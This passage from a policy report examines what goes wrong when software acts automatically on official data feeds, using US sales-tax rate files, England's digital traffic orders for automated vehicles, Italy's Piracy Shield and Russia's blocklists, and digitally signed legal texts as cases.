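| 1 October 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 January 2026 | 1 December 2025 | 13 | 2 |
| 1 April 2026 | 1 March 2026 | 4 | 4 |

In the two weeks after the release of 1 June 2026, states posted another nine updates. The log does not include reasons, and an update could correct a wrong rate or add a new street, so the log cannot be used to calculate how often the files are wrong. The month between release and activation is still useful, because most of the replacements arrived before the old data could affect a sale.

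South Dakota had more trouble in 2021. The log has six entries for its boundary file, dated between 21 July and 11 August, that now carry the warning "do not use". One was an attempt to go back to the file from May. On 12 August the state went back further, to a file whose name dates it to August 2020. A seller that loaded every new file promptly would have used several bad ones in three weeks, and might have been better off missing the updates.

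The log also has errors. The file name for an April 2025 Arkansas update begins with Georgia's code, and a Wyoming file from April 2026 has 2025 in its name. A person would probably notice, but software that chose files by name could load the wrong one or skip the right one. The board emails notices of updates, as the eCFR does.

Reliance protection also weakens one of the checks on these files. In the $1,000 example, the seller loses nothing and its customers save money, so neither has much reason to report the error. If the file had listed 8.0 per cent, the customers would have paid $1,000 too much, but few people would notice 25 cents on a $50 order. The seller spends least by loading every official file without checking it, so the state is left as the main checker of its own files.

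The members review one another's laws every year, and their recent disputes have been more about those laws than about the files. In a 2024 notice on possible sanctions, the board objected that Nebraska had different state rates in different places and that Ohio's tax holiday covered tangible goods in general. The agreement allows holidays only for items that its library of definitions specifically defines. Nebraska changed its law in June 2025, and the board accepted the change that October. Bloomberg Tax's *Nebraska Falls Back in Compliance With Sales Tax Uniformity Pact* (2025) explains that the agreement is not legally binding and carries no fines, though the board can remove a state that breaks the rules.

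In early 2026 the board found Georgia and Ohio out of compliance and invited public comments on possible sanctions until 4 March. One of Georgia's breaches concerned the duty to relieve sellers of tax on exempt sales. Both states were still full members in August, when the board published its next compliance report and set 16 September as the date to review the few states with problems.

### Beyond rates

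A tax rate is well suited to reliance protection. Anyone can check the file against the county's decision, and working out the loss takes one multiplication. The seller has to supply only an address, which it can document. Governments also lose revenue when their files give too low a rate, so they have a reason to correct them.

The members also changed their laws so that they would fit in a file. A county or city can generally have only one sales tax rate, and a state can add only one further rate, for food and drugs. Zip code areas were harder because they often cross tax boundaries. Under the 2016 text, states had to use the lowest rate in the area. Since 2024 that has been required only for the small areas with nine-digit codes. For a five-digit area, a state can choose the highest rate, the lowest or a blend.

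If one side of an area charges 7 per cent and the other 8, the file might therefore list 7.5 per cent, a rate that no council voted for. A buyer on the cheaper side who ignored the request for an address has no right to a refund of the difference. The members accepted that some buyers would pay slightly the wrong tax so that software could apply the rule. The Assistant also gives its users simple answers, but the underlying law remains as complicated as before.

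The taxability matrix extends reliance protection from rates to categories of product. Washington excuses a seller that charged the wrong tax because of an error in the matrix, but the wording of this protection does not cover a seller that put a product in the wrong category. This limit matters for new kinds of product. Bloomberg Tax's *Sales Tax Group Seeks to Help States Avoid Federal Law Conflicts* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the board announced plans to let states exempt digital audiovisual works sold for educational purposes. A matrix can show whether a state grants that exemption, but the seller or its agent still has to decide whether a video course on wine tasting is educational, and the matrix does not excuse a wrong decision.

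A state could settle that question by ruling on wine courses and adding a line to its table. Once officials have made that judgement, software can look up the result and every seller can rely on it. This is worth the effort for products that many people sell. A table entry would not help the graduate with the MBA, because the answer there depends on facts about one person's job and studies.

The IRS could promise to honour the Assistant's answers if the facts the user entered were true. Users would then have a motive to describe themselves in whatever way produced the best answer, and the IRS could not check until later. It could instead waive penalties but still collect the tax, which would cost less and leave the graduate with a smaller bill. Under either promise, the user would need a dated copy of the questions and answers. An agency that had to pay for its wrong answers would also have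 a reason to make the Assistant send more unclear questions to a person.

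## Digital traffic orders and automated vehicles

A wrong speed limit in a feed can lead to a crash before anyone corrects it, whereas a state can refund tax that it collected because of a wrong file. England is building a data feed of its road rules. Traffic authorities, mainly local councils, set local speed limits, close roads, ban turns and restrict parking through legal documents called traffic regulation orders. Most orders are on paper. Under the plan, each authority will also send the contents of its orders as data to a central service run by the Department for Transport. Anyone can already register and download the data for free.

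The Department for Transport wants the data to improve satnav routes and support automated vehicles. In 2018 it found that private companies had to collect the contents of orders by hand, according to its *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. Valtech, a consultancy that worked on a common data model in 2020 and 2021, found no common standard and recommended making the model compulsory.

### A power still waiting for regulations

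Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers require authorities to supply data about permanent, experimental and temporary traffic orders. The Secretary of State can do this for England and the Welsh Ministers for Wales. The power does not extend to Scotland or Northern Ireland.

The section came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, but it places no duty on authorities until ministers make regulations. The department consulted on a draft from 23 January to 21 March 2025, as HAUC(UK)'s *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders* (2025) announced. On 29 September 2026, AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* reported that the regulations had still not gone before Parliament. AppyWay, which sells software for traffic orders,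 also writes that the Act already makes digital data a legal requirement, but this will be true only when the regulations take effect.

AppyWay expects councils to have about 12 weeks to comply after the regulations pass. Causeway, a competing supplier, thinks the regulations may not appear until spring 2027. The duty will cover new and changed orders first. Highways Magazine's *Huge milestone for digital TROs sees final private phase launched* (2024) describes a later deadline for the archive of old orders, some of which may be in filing cabinets. So for years, a vehicle will not be able to assume that a missing record means no restriction applies.

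Section 93 also lets the regulations require data to follow a specified model "as it exists from time to time". The department expects the regulations to specify its own data model, which it says it may change without notice. Officials could then change what every authority must send, and the vocabulary vehicles rely on, without new regulations.

### One temporary speed limit

Suppose a council plans to repair an unlit country road where the national limit of 60 miles per hour applies. It publishes notice that it intends to make a temporary order lowering the limit to 30 miles per hour from 1 to 14 June, and makes the order at least seven days later.

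The council's software supplier then helps turn the order into a record containing the new limit, its location and its dates. This encoding is simpler than encoding a tax law. The council or supplier can mark the location as a line along the road or as a polygon around it. Causeway says most of the permanent and temporary orders in the service come through its software, so a fault in that software could affect many councils at once.

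A supplier needs the Department for Transport's approval and must successfully publish test records before it can send live ones, according to the department's *Register for the D-TRO Service*. The council remains responsible for making sure each record is complete, as the department's *What is a ‘Full’ D-TRO Record?* explains.

The central service checks each record's form. According to the Department for Transport's *Validation*, a speed limit must be one of seven values from 10 to 70, the coordinates must lie within Great Britain, the start must come before the end, and the authority's code must match the sender. A record that gives 50 instead of 30, or names a road in the next village, would still pass. The department's *TRO-Modelling Key Concepts* says the service does not accept scans or electronic copies of orders, so it cannot compare the record with the order.

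Next, a map company fetches the record and fits the coordinates to its own map. It may also have to interpret the rule, because a record can give the limit only as "national speed limit". The Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model* leaves the data user to work out the class of road. For cars, the national limit is 60 mph on a single carriageway and 70 mph on a dual carriageway, so a company that misclassifies a road gets its limit wrong. Finally, the vehicle receives the map update and may compare it with the signs its cameras detect.

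| Who handles the limit | Possible error | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The order names the wrong road or dates | The council amends or revokes the order and updates the record |
| Software supplier | The record says 50 instead of 30 | The council or supplier sends a new version marked "errorFix" |
| Central service | A format conversion fills a gap with a false value | The department repairs the conversion, or the council sends the record again |
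| Map company | The limit appears on a parallel road | The company corrects its own map |
| Vehicle | It uses an old copy or misreads a sign | It fetches the current data, or its developer improves the software |

After the council sends a correction, the map company and the vehicle must both still fetch it. If the works start late, the council can send an "informationUpdate", which changes only the planned start and end, and both must fetch that too. A separate mechanism reports whether the works are actually occupying the road.

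### How much of the data is right

Causeway reports that the service holds around 130,000 orders from 200 authorities and has more than 250 registered data users. It also estimates that authorities make hundreds of thousands of orders a year, so the collection is far from complete.

The trials focused more on whether the data model could represent real orders than on whether the records were accurate. The department and its contractors tried the model with eight local authorities in 2019 and 2020, then with real orders from four authorities in 2021 and 2022. More than 30 authorities joined the private trial that began in October 2024. The department concludes that the model can encode "a significant majority" of orders, but its history of the trials does not include the number of records that matched the signed order.

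The best public evidence of faults comes from the department's plan for converting old records to a newer format. The Department for Transport's *Upversioning* explains that the service did not fully check the structure of records before version 3.4 of the model, and that these records vary widely. Many of the conversions only tidy the format, but others insert information that the authority never supplied:

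- If an order that should have an in-force date lacks one, the conversion sets it to 1 January 2025.
- If a record lacks a street reference number, the conversion enters zero.
- If a record in one older format has an empty list of conditions, the conversion adds a condition about local residents.
- If a record in certain older formats has the type "temporary speed limit", the conversion changes the type to "DEPRECATED".

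A limit that began in June 2025 could therefore appear to have been in force since January. The record may still have the right start time in another field, but software that used the in-force date would get the wrong date. After the last of these changes, software might have to read the free-text description to tell that the record concerns a speed limit. The department can change the version of the council's order that vehicles fetch in this way, but not the order itself.

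The department does not plan to keep every version of a record, so someone investigating an old journey may not be able to recover the original from the service. The vehicle's developer would need its own dated log.

### When the order, the sign and the data disagree

The data has no legal force of its own. The department's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) calls a digital order an extract and "not a legal document", and Causeway confirms that the signed or sealed order remains definitive. A sign cannot create a speed limit without an order or statute, but it affects whether a driver can be punished. Section 85 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 generally bars conviction for exceeding a limit on an unlit road unless signs indicate the limit. A temporary limit can therefore be valid but unenforceable if nobody put up the signs.

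Ministers may make regulations under section 93 only if they think the data will help information to be "communicated to or acted upon by" automated vehicles or other driving equipment. The section anticipates vehicles that act on the data, but does not tell them what to do when a sign contradicts it. A developer could make the vehicle follow the data, the signs or whichever limit is lower. On the country road, these designs would produce the following speeds:

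| Situation | Limit under the order | Follow the data | Follow the signs | Follow the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works under way, 30 signs up, record missing | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Works under way, signs missing, record says 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Order ended, signs gone, record still says 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Order ended, 30 signs left up, record removed | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

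None of the three designs is right every time. In the second and third rows, the vehicle has the same evidence (a 30 limit on record and a road without signs), but the correct limits differ. The same problem arises in the first and fourth rows. Choosing the lower limit avoids speeding, but in the third row the vehicle travels at half the speed that other drivers may reasonably expect.

To tell these situations apart, the vehicle needs another source of information, such as the council's report that the works are occupying the road. The vehicle could also report the conflict for a person to investigate. ISO/TC 204's *24315-1 METR ConOps*, notes from workshops for an international standard on electronic traffic rules, recommends letting any capable vehicle send such reports, with a photograph if possible. The notes, last modified in February 2022, also advise the data's distributor not to publicise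 a conflict until someone has confirmed it, so other vehicles would meet the same contradiction without warning until then.

### Warning a driver or controlling the vehicle

Many cars with human drivers already depend on speed-limit data. EU rules require a speed warning in most new cars, and Causeway reports a recent announcement that the UK will do the same. If the warning is wrong, the driver can look at the road and ignore it. Causeway is concerned that drivers who receive too many false warnings will switch the system off, though it gives no error rates.

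An automated vehicle that uses the same data may brake or accelerate before a person can intervene, so an error rate measured for warnings would only partly indicate the danger. If a system shows the right limit for 95 per cent of a test route, the errors in the remaining 5 per cent could be limits that are slightly too low on empty roads, or a limit of 60 shown beside roadworks where the real limit is lower. A useful test would record the size and direction of each error and whether the map or the camera caused it. A map company can correct an old record, but that will not stop a camera from reading a sign meant for the slip road.

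### Who answers for wrong data

Much of the UK's legal regime for automated vehicles is not yet in force. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks Part 1, which sets out how vehicles will be authorised as self-driving, as prospective. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* describes the provisions on passenger services that started in May 2026 as the first significant operational parts of the Act to take effect.

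Under Part 1, a company will answer to the regulator for how an authorised vehicle drives. The vehicle must be able to travel legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The company could argue that a single speeding incident caused by an error in a council's data is within that acceptable risk. It would have a weaker case if its vehicles repeatedly followed data that their cameras contradicted.

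Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while an authorised feature is in control. Anyone who relies on this immunity in court has to prove that they qualify, so they may need the vehicle's records. If someone is injured, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 generally makes the vehicle's insurer pay first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the developer, the map company or the council.

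Recovering it from the government would be difficult. The department publishes the data under the Open Government Licence, which provides information "as is" and excludes the provider's liability for errors as far as the law allows. Section 93 has no equivalent of the protection that American states give sellers who rely on state tax files. The developer therefore has a strong reason to check the data before its vehicles act on it.

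### Acting on data that no sign confirms

A vehicle that relies on signs will miss some valid rules, because signs fall down and hedges or lorries hide them. The ISO/TC 204 notes also include rules that authorities never post on signs. Data can reach a vehicle before it sets off, which is especially useful for road closures. *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs* (Moran, 2025) reports that a coalition of technology suppliers and data users asked the government for a firm national deadline in July 2025. AppyWay's chief executive led the appeal, and the company would sell more software if the duty began.

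One argument against relying on the data is that the vehicle cannot tell whether a sign is missing or the record is outdated, while the drivers around it see only the road. Relying on the data also gives more power to whoever runs the feed. The ISO/TC 204 notes assume that automated vehicles will not work once their downloaded rules expire, though each manufacturer would set its own policy. Under a strict policy, a long outage could immobilise vehicles that have no controls for a human driver. The notes warn against letting the rules expire while such a car is parked.

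The harm a mistake can do also depends on the kind of rule. Causeway is working with the department and Oxfordshire to add height restrictions to the service, because vehicles hit bridges about 1,600 times a year in Britain. A lorry that avoids a bridge because of a false height limit loses a few minutes, but one that relies on a record overstating the clearance may hit the bridge. It makes sense to let unconfirmed data add restrictions when the vehicle plans its route, but not override a stricter sign that the vehicle detects.

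Speed limits are harder to handle, because braking sharply for a limit that does not exist can cause a collision. A vehicle could slow gradually and look for signs of roadworks, or ask a remote operator for help. Even a false closure can do harm when many vehicles use the same feed. The connected vehicles might all turn down the same narrow lane, while human drivers would see that the road is open and carry on.

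## Compulsory internet blocklists in Italy and Russia

Unlike the developer of an automated vehicle, who can decide how far to trust a council's data, an internet provider in Italy or Russia must block any site on the national blocklist or risk a fine. The provider's software usually loads new entries before anyone at the company has read them. These systems are conventional filters rather than AI agents, but both countries show what can happen when nobody has to check a change before it takes effect.

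A blocklist can identify its target by domain name or IP address. A domain name, such as example.org, is what a user types. An IP address is the number that other computers use to reach the machine behind the name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses. Many unrelated sites can share one address, and hosting companies reassign addresses from one customer to another, so blocking an address can also block lawful sites not named in the order. This is called overblocking.

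### Thirty minutes to block a football match

A blocking order is of little use to a broadcaster once the live match has ended. In July 2023 Italy's parliament unanimously passed a law that gives providers 30 minutes to block a reported stream. Piracy Shield, the platform that carries the reports, has run since 1 February 2024, according to the communications regulator AGCOM's guide to joining it, *Guida all'Accreditamento* (2025). *90th Minute*, a study by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues led from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, reports that the platform was donated to AGCOM by SP Tech, an IT firm closely associated with an intellectual property law practice.

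Owners and licensees of rights to live broadcasts may submit reports. A company applies through an online portal and attaches a list of the rights it holds. AGCOM checks the application before issuing a password. AGCOM prefers that trade associations with experience of fighting piracy do the reporting, but the guide does not limit access to those associations.

The rights holder first asks AGCOM for an emergency order. Under the regulation AGCOM adopted in July 2025, officials grant the order if a summary review shows a clear infringement and a threat of imminent, serious and irreparable harm. They have three days to decide. The rights holder can ask for the order to cover any other address that later carries the same broadcast, and can then add addresses itself.

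For each new address, the rights holder uploads proof that the illegal stream is running and declares, on its own responsibility, that the address mainly serves piracy. The platform checks the report's "conformity and completeness" and sends it to the providers, which have 30 minutes to act. The regulation lets AGCOM call on the financial and postal police to help with this check. Sommese and colleagues report that, in practice, the platform stores the proof for the record and triggers the block automatically, and that neither AGCOM nor the providers assess the claim first.

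AGCOM therefore makes the general order and runs the feed, while a private company chooses most of the individual targets. The regulation requires companies that report targets to use "the utmost diligence" and leave out any with a high risk of overblocking. A company that breaks the rules can lose its access to the platform, but only after providers have acted on its reports.

### What changed in October 2024

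Parliament amended the law on 7 October 2024, eight months after the platform opened. The changes made it easier to justify a block and created a way to have one lifted.

| | At launch | After October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an address that justifies blocking it | Solely illegal | Predominantly illegal |
| Who must act | Any service involved in giving access to the site | The law also names VPNs and public DNS services anywhere in the world |
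| Objection by a site caught by accident | No formal route | Anyone with a "qualified interest" can ask AGCOM to lift the block |
| Old blocks | No procedure for releasing them | AGCOM orders the release of blocks at least six months old when providers' systems are full |

The law does not define "predominantly". AGCOM's *Resolution No 209/25/CONS* (2025) says the term requires a case-by-case assessment based on proportionality and reasonableness. Suppose one address hosts the sites of twenty small businesses and a pirate stream that attracts 95 per cent of the traffic during a match. The address is predominantly illegal by traffic but about 95 per cent lawful by number of sites. The rights holder, who has an interest in the outcome, chooses which measure to use during the match.

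The owner of an affected site can object, but must know about the block to do so. A provider or other recipient of the order has ten days from the block to complain. Anyone else with a qualified interest has ten days from learning that the block does not meet the law's requirements. Sommese and colleagues give a limit of five days, which the 2025 regulation has replaced or corrected. AGCOM's board has ten days to rule on a complaint, and the block stays in place in the meantime.

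AGCOM does not notify the owners of sites reported in this way. It says that the automated procedure has to work within a very short time, and that providers redirect visitors to a page explaining how to complain. But owners see that page only if they try to open the site from Italy. A hotel in Portugal may learn of the block only when Italian guests stop writing. AGCOM has also refused requests for the full list, so a hosting company can't search it for its own addresses. Since 2025 anyone has been able to check a single address or name on AGCOM's website, but they have to suspect a block first.

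### Google Drive, 19 October 2024

At 18:56 on a Saturday, twelve days after the amendments, a rights holder reported drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain Google uses to deliver Google Drive files and support YouTube. Internet providers blocked it, and people across Italy lost access to their documents.

According to Sommese's 2026 conference talk, *Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright*, the block ended at about 00:20, nearly five and a half hours after it began. Some users had trouble into the next day because DNS servers had kept copies of the blocked result. Sommese mentions a claim that somebody had stored playlists for illegal streams on Google Drive. If so, the rights holder may have had proof of piracy and still chosen a target that millions of other people were using.

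Anyone who knew the name would have recognised the mistake in seconds, but the procedure did not require anyone to check. A similar error had occurred in February 2024, when a rights holder reported an address belonging to Cloudflare, an American company that delivers web pages for other sites. More than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy, and Sommese says the disruption lasted around 40 hours.

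AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi proposed suspending the platform. Four days after the Google block, AGCOM (2024) announced that its board had rejected the proposal by a majority. AGCOM reported in the same statement that the platform had disabled more than 25,000 domain names and 7,000 addresses.

### Checking a secret list

These two incidents became public because the victims were so large. To find smaller ones, Sommese and colleagues needed the list itself. Italian network engineers had been discussing a copy on GitHub, which its anonymous publisher described as random data. The researchers checked 7,624 of its addresses against AGCOM's lookup page, working by hand because the page asks visitors to prove they are human. For the rest, they used a similar page run by Infotech, an Italian provider, after finding that its answers generally matched AGCOM's.

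The leaked list was real, and after validation it covered more than 99 per cent of the IP addresses and 94 per cent of the domain names in Infotech's published totals of active blocks. By 4 June 2025 the platform had blocked 10,918 addresses, and all but 152 were still blocked. It had also blocked 42,654 domain names, of which 18,849 were still blocked. All these blocks resulted from 3,782 reports by rights holders, 68 per cent of them sent at weekends.

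The team then looked for other sites that depended on the blocked addresses and names. It used a project that scans about 262 million domain names a day, and also scanned 1.8 billion more-specific names once. It left out every name that a rights holder had ever reported directly, assuming those reports were right, so the results don't include mistakes like the one with Google Drive.

| Domain names caught by a block on something else, June 2025 | Number |
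|---|---|
| Fully affected | 6,712 |
| Partly affected, with some addresses still reachable | 402 |
| Responded to a request for a web page | 1,931 |
| Confirmed as unrelated to streaming | 510 |
| Related to streaming | 617 |
| Impossible to classify, such as parked domains | 804 |

The 7,114 affected names include some whose email or DNS servers were blocked, and most of the names did not return a page. Among the working sites that the researchers could classify, slightly more than half did involve streaming, so the total is not a count of innocent websites. The 510 unrelated sites are the firmest finding because a person looked at each one. That number is a minimum, since the scans do not cover the whole internet and the team counted only websites, not other services that might have failed.

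Blocks on 131 addresses caused 508 of the 510 cases, and three of those addresses each took down more than 60 sites. The affected sites included 19 Albanian sites that shared one address, and the site of an Italian marketing company, which customers in Italy could not reach. A car mechanic, a nunnery and an accountant in Italy still had working sites, but one of the two DNS servers they relied on was blocked, so a fault in the other would have cut them off.

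Many of these blocks probably began as accurate reports. A pirate rents an address for a few weekends, a rights holder reports it, and the pirate leaves. The hosting company then gives the address to someone else, who inherits the block. The team identified 453 addresses that entered the leasing market only after the platform had blocked them, and 451 of those were still blocked. The blocks affected domains for about 320 days on average. Prado, one of the study's authors, adds in the summary *Live-Event Blocking at Scale* that many owners don't know about the block until a user complains or an email fails.

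A Portuguese hosting company rented an IP address that AGCOM's Piracy Shield platform had blocked in early February 2024. In May, 325 domain names depended on that address. The company noticed that emails to Italian customers were not arriving and asked its supplier for another address, which ended a 16-day disruption. It did not know about Piracy Shield until the researchers contacted it, so it could not have met any deadline for filing a complaint.

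Of 6,630 blocked domain names with a known address history, 5,259 later acquired at least one new address, and 4,039 pointed to an address that was not on the list. The researchers treat this only as a sign of possible evasion, because sites also change addresses for ordinary reasons. Still, it suggests that old entries become much less useful against piracy but continue to harm whoever uses the address next.

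### The regulator's defence

AGCOM argues that rights to live events need protection during the event. Its 2025 resolution cites a May 2023 European Commission recommendation urging prompt action against pirated live broadcasts. In AGCOM's view, its rules balance copyright against freedom of expression, because rights holders must prove their claims and avoid targeting shared infrastructure such as content delivery networks, and anyone affected can complain. It also notes that the courts have upheld its powers.

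In one of those rulings, on 22 January 2024, the regional administrative court for Lazio rejected a challenge by an association of providers. *Poteri pubblici e privati nella tutela del diritto d’autore online* (Lorusso, 2024) uses the case to examine how Italian law on automated administrative decisions applies to the platform. The ruling supports AGCOM's authority to create such a system, but it doesn't show how well the system works, because the platform had not yet gone live.

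AGCOM does not hold a hearing before each block because blocks must take effect quickly, but that does not justify keeping a block in place for months after the match. A provider could apply the block within 30 minutes and lift it when the match ends, unless a person had confirmed that the address was used only for piracy. Rights holders would have the extra work of reporting a persistent pirate again the following week, but they already send most of their reports at weekends.

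France offers a partial comparison. Since 2022 its regulator has verified each report from a rights holder before providers act, and every block has had a fixed duration. Sommese and colleagues found few complaints of overblocking there and think the time limits are probably why. But France also had prior review, so its record does not show how much each safeguard contributed. France has since passed a bill that would allow immediate blocking. In Spain, providers block streams in real time under a court order, and they have also blocked lawful sites that share Cloudflare's addresses.

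AGCOM continues to expand the list. Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance* reports totals of over 65,000 domain names and around 14,000 addresses since the launch. By October 2026 the totals had passed 121,000 domain names and 20,000 addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). According to Sommese, the regulator presents such numbers as proof of success and has taken no action in response to the study. The totals count wrong and right blocks alike, so they measure only how much is blocked.

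### Cloudflare's refusal

Most Italian providers connected their systems to the platform. Cloudflare refused, and its case tests whether the recipient of a compulsory feed can insist on checking it first. Cloudflare matters to AGCOM because the company runs a public DNS service, which can give users the address of a site that their own provider has blocked, and because AGCOM says that a very large share of the blocked sites use Cloudflare to deliver their streams.

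In February 2025 AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to disable the names and addresses reported through the platform. At the end of December it fined the company €14,247,698.56 for failing to comply. Giomi cast the only vote against. According to heise online's *Cloudflare record fine*, AGCOM reasoned that a company with Cloudflare's technical skill could implement targeted blocks promptly.

Nemeroff and Terrell present Cloudflare's position in *Standing up for the open Internet*, a post on the company's blog. They object that private companies decide what to block, and that site owners can neither challenge a block beforehand nor get effective redress afterwards. They also argue that Italian law caps the fine at 2 per cent of revenue in Italy, or about €140,000, but that AGCOM based it on worldwide revenue. According to Cloudflare, a court ordered AGCOM in December 2025 to hand over the records behind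 the blocking orders, but the regulator offered only to let Cloudflare inspect some of them under supervision in Naples.

Cloudflare also argued that it could not obey because it had no access to the list, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare faces €14.2 million fine from Italian regulator over piracy enforcement*. This argument is weaker than its others, since Cloudflare lacked access because it had declined to join. But a provider that joins to see the entries must also start blocking them within 30 minutes, so it cannot inspect the feed before agreeing to follow it.

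The Lazio court rejected all of Cloudflare's challenges as inadmissible, late or unfounded, according to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*. Cloudflare had argued that Portugal, where it has its registered European office, should regulate it, and that AGCOM had not verified whether the reports it received were reliable. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* (2026) dates the judgment to 24 June 2026, while Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* gives 17 July. Cloudflare announced an appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

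If the judgment stands, an operator in Italy that doubts an entry must block it before contesting it. Large companies can afford to contest entries in court, but a small provider doesn't have the lawyers, and half an hour is too little time for it to examine what it is blocking.

### Russia's banned domains

In Russia, providers could block the wrong sites even when the entries were correct. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, maintains a register of banned websites, and providers must download it and block what it contains. Monitoring devices in the providers' networks test whether customers can still open banned sites, and a provider that lets one through can be fined. The devices don't test whether lawful sites still work, so providers have a reason to block too much rather than too little.

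A register entry often names a domain, but some providers had equipment that could block only IP addresses. Their software therefore looked up the domain's current address in the DNS and blocked it. The domain's owner controls which address the DNS lists. Owners change it whenever they move to a new host, and nobody checks that the new address belongs to them.

In 2017, people who controlled banned domains pointed them at the addresses of other people's sites. Some of the domains had lapsed after the ban, so new owners could register them cheaply while they were still in the register. When providers' software looked up the banned domains, it received the addresses of lawful services and blocked them for their customers. No one had to break into the register or forge an order, because the software was working as designed on genuine entries.

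Roskomnadzor responded by giving providers a list of important sites that they must not block. Such a list works quickly, because software can check each address against it before acting, and it prevents the most damaging mistakes. However, it is likely to include banks and ministries but not small sites such as a dentist's, which remain as exposed as before. If the exemption applies to an address, any banned site that shares the address becomes reachable again. The list also goes out of date when an exempt service moves, and someone has to decide which services are important enough to include.

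Even a careful official would struggle to make the list of protected addresses complete. A hospital's booking page may depend on a payment company, which depends on a hosting firm, which depends on a DNS provider. Sommese and colleagues consider such a list a good start for Italy, but they warn that operators of critical services often don't know all the outside services they rely on.

The weakness was still there in March 2019, when attackers used banned domains in the same way against Yandex, the company behind Russia's most popular search engine. Some small providers blocked part of its network. Larger providers could afford equipment that inspects individual requests, so they passed Yandex traffic through it to stop banned pages without blocking whole addresses. The inspection slowed Yandex's services for their customers.

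Providers look up a blocked domain's current address, which keeps the block effective when the site moves but also lets the domain's owner choose which addresses are blocked. Roskomnadzor could prevent this by requiring providers to block only addresses that officials had entered in the register. But the owner could then escape the block by moving to a new address, as the Italian pirates appear to do, and the site would stay reachable until an official updated the entry.

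### Authorised mistakes and outside steering

An authorised company in Italy put the wrong target into the feed, and no one reviewed the entry. Russian officials entered the right target, but outsiders later changed what the entry referred to. A provider would need different checks to protect itself against each problem.

| Possible check | Google Drive reported as a pirate site | Banned Russian domain pointed at a lawful site |
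|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the regulator sent the entry | Finds nothing wrong | Finds nothing wrong |
| Have a person read the entry before activation | Would probably stop it | Finds nothing wrong, because the named site is banned |
| Check who else uses the target | Would stop it | Works only if repeated whenever the address changes |
| End the block after a few hours | Limits the harm to one evening | Defeats the purpose of a lasting ban |

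The two systems also differ in who can be held responsible. AGCOM knows which company sent each report, and Italian law makes that company responsible for its accuracy. AGCOM can withdraw the company's access, though outsiders cannot see how often it does. The people who redirected Russian domains had no official role or access that could be withdrawn; they only owned domains that official entries referred to.

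The two problems can also occur together. The Twente team found 119 domain names that someone had re-registered after Piracy Shield blocked them. Some of the new owners may have had nothing to do with piracy and inherited a ban meant for someone else. Nobody deliberately directed these blocks at the new owners, but a review on the day of the report would not have prevented them, because the report was correct then.

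A payments agent could fail as Russia's blocklist did. Suppose a regulator forbids payments to a fraudulent company and tells banks to find its current account numbers in a public business directory, where the company can edit its own page. If the company adds a hospital's account number, every agent that follows the rule will refuse to pay the hospital. This can happen even though the regulator's text is authentic and a lawyer at each bank has approved it, because the bank reviewed only the rule and not the directory data it points to. Language-model agents are vulnerable to a related problem, prompt injection, in which the outside material contains instructions instead of misleading data.

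An operator can reduce the risk by recording what each reference covered when a person approved the rule. If a rule covered two account numbers on Monday and forty on Tuesday, the software can keep applying the first two and hold the other thirty-eight for a person to review. The fraudulent company could use the delay to receive money through a new account, so a regulator may prefer the agent to block new accounts before review. The regulator would then need to set a short expiry for such blocks and tell the affected account holders, which AGCOM does not do for the sites on its list.

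## Signed law and authentic updates that are wrong

The people who manipulated Russia's blocklist did not need to forge an entry. When someone does forge or alter a rule, software can detect it by checking a digital signature. Fourteen U.S. jurisdictions, including Washington, D.C., Baltimore and the state of Maryland, secure their published law this way, using a system called The Archive Framework (TAF). In *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF*, Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues explain how the system works and test it against simulated attacks.

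Signatures do not protect against mistakes in genuine files. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a genuine update that crashed millions of computers. In August 2025, the Library of Congress accidentally dropped part of the US Constitution from its website.

### The duty to authenticate

In July 2011 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for American states to adopt, approved the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act. The Library of Congress's *Official, Authenticated, Preserved, and Accessible* explains that the Act covers legal material that a state publishes only online, as well as online versions that a state designates as official when it also prints the material. The publisher must preserve the material, keep it permanently available to the public, and give readers a way to check that it is unaltered. The Act lets the publisher choose the technology.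 More than 20 states have enacted it, according to Vaderna and colleagues.

In 2017, Washington, D.C. began modernising how it publishes its statutes. When it adopted the Act, it needed a way to verify its laws over the long term. NYU's *Preserving the Letter and the Context of the Law Through TAF* reports that Open Law Library, a nonprofit, created TAF in 2019 with a security laboratory at the university.

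### Hashes, signatures and a chain of versions

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one digit of a tax rate gives a completely different one. Someone who knows the right hash can check a copy of a thousand-page legal code by computing the copy's hash and comparing the two. But an attacker who alters the file can also compute a new hash, so the reader needs to know that the hash came from the publisher.

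To sign a file digitally, the publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and makes the other public. The publisher's software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash.

TAF stores laws in Git, a program that software developers use to keep track of versions. Git gives each version an identifier, which is a hash of its contents together with the identifier of the version before it:

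identifier of version n = H(contents of version n, identifier of version n − 1)

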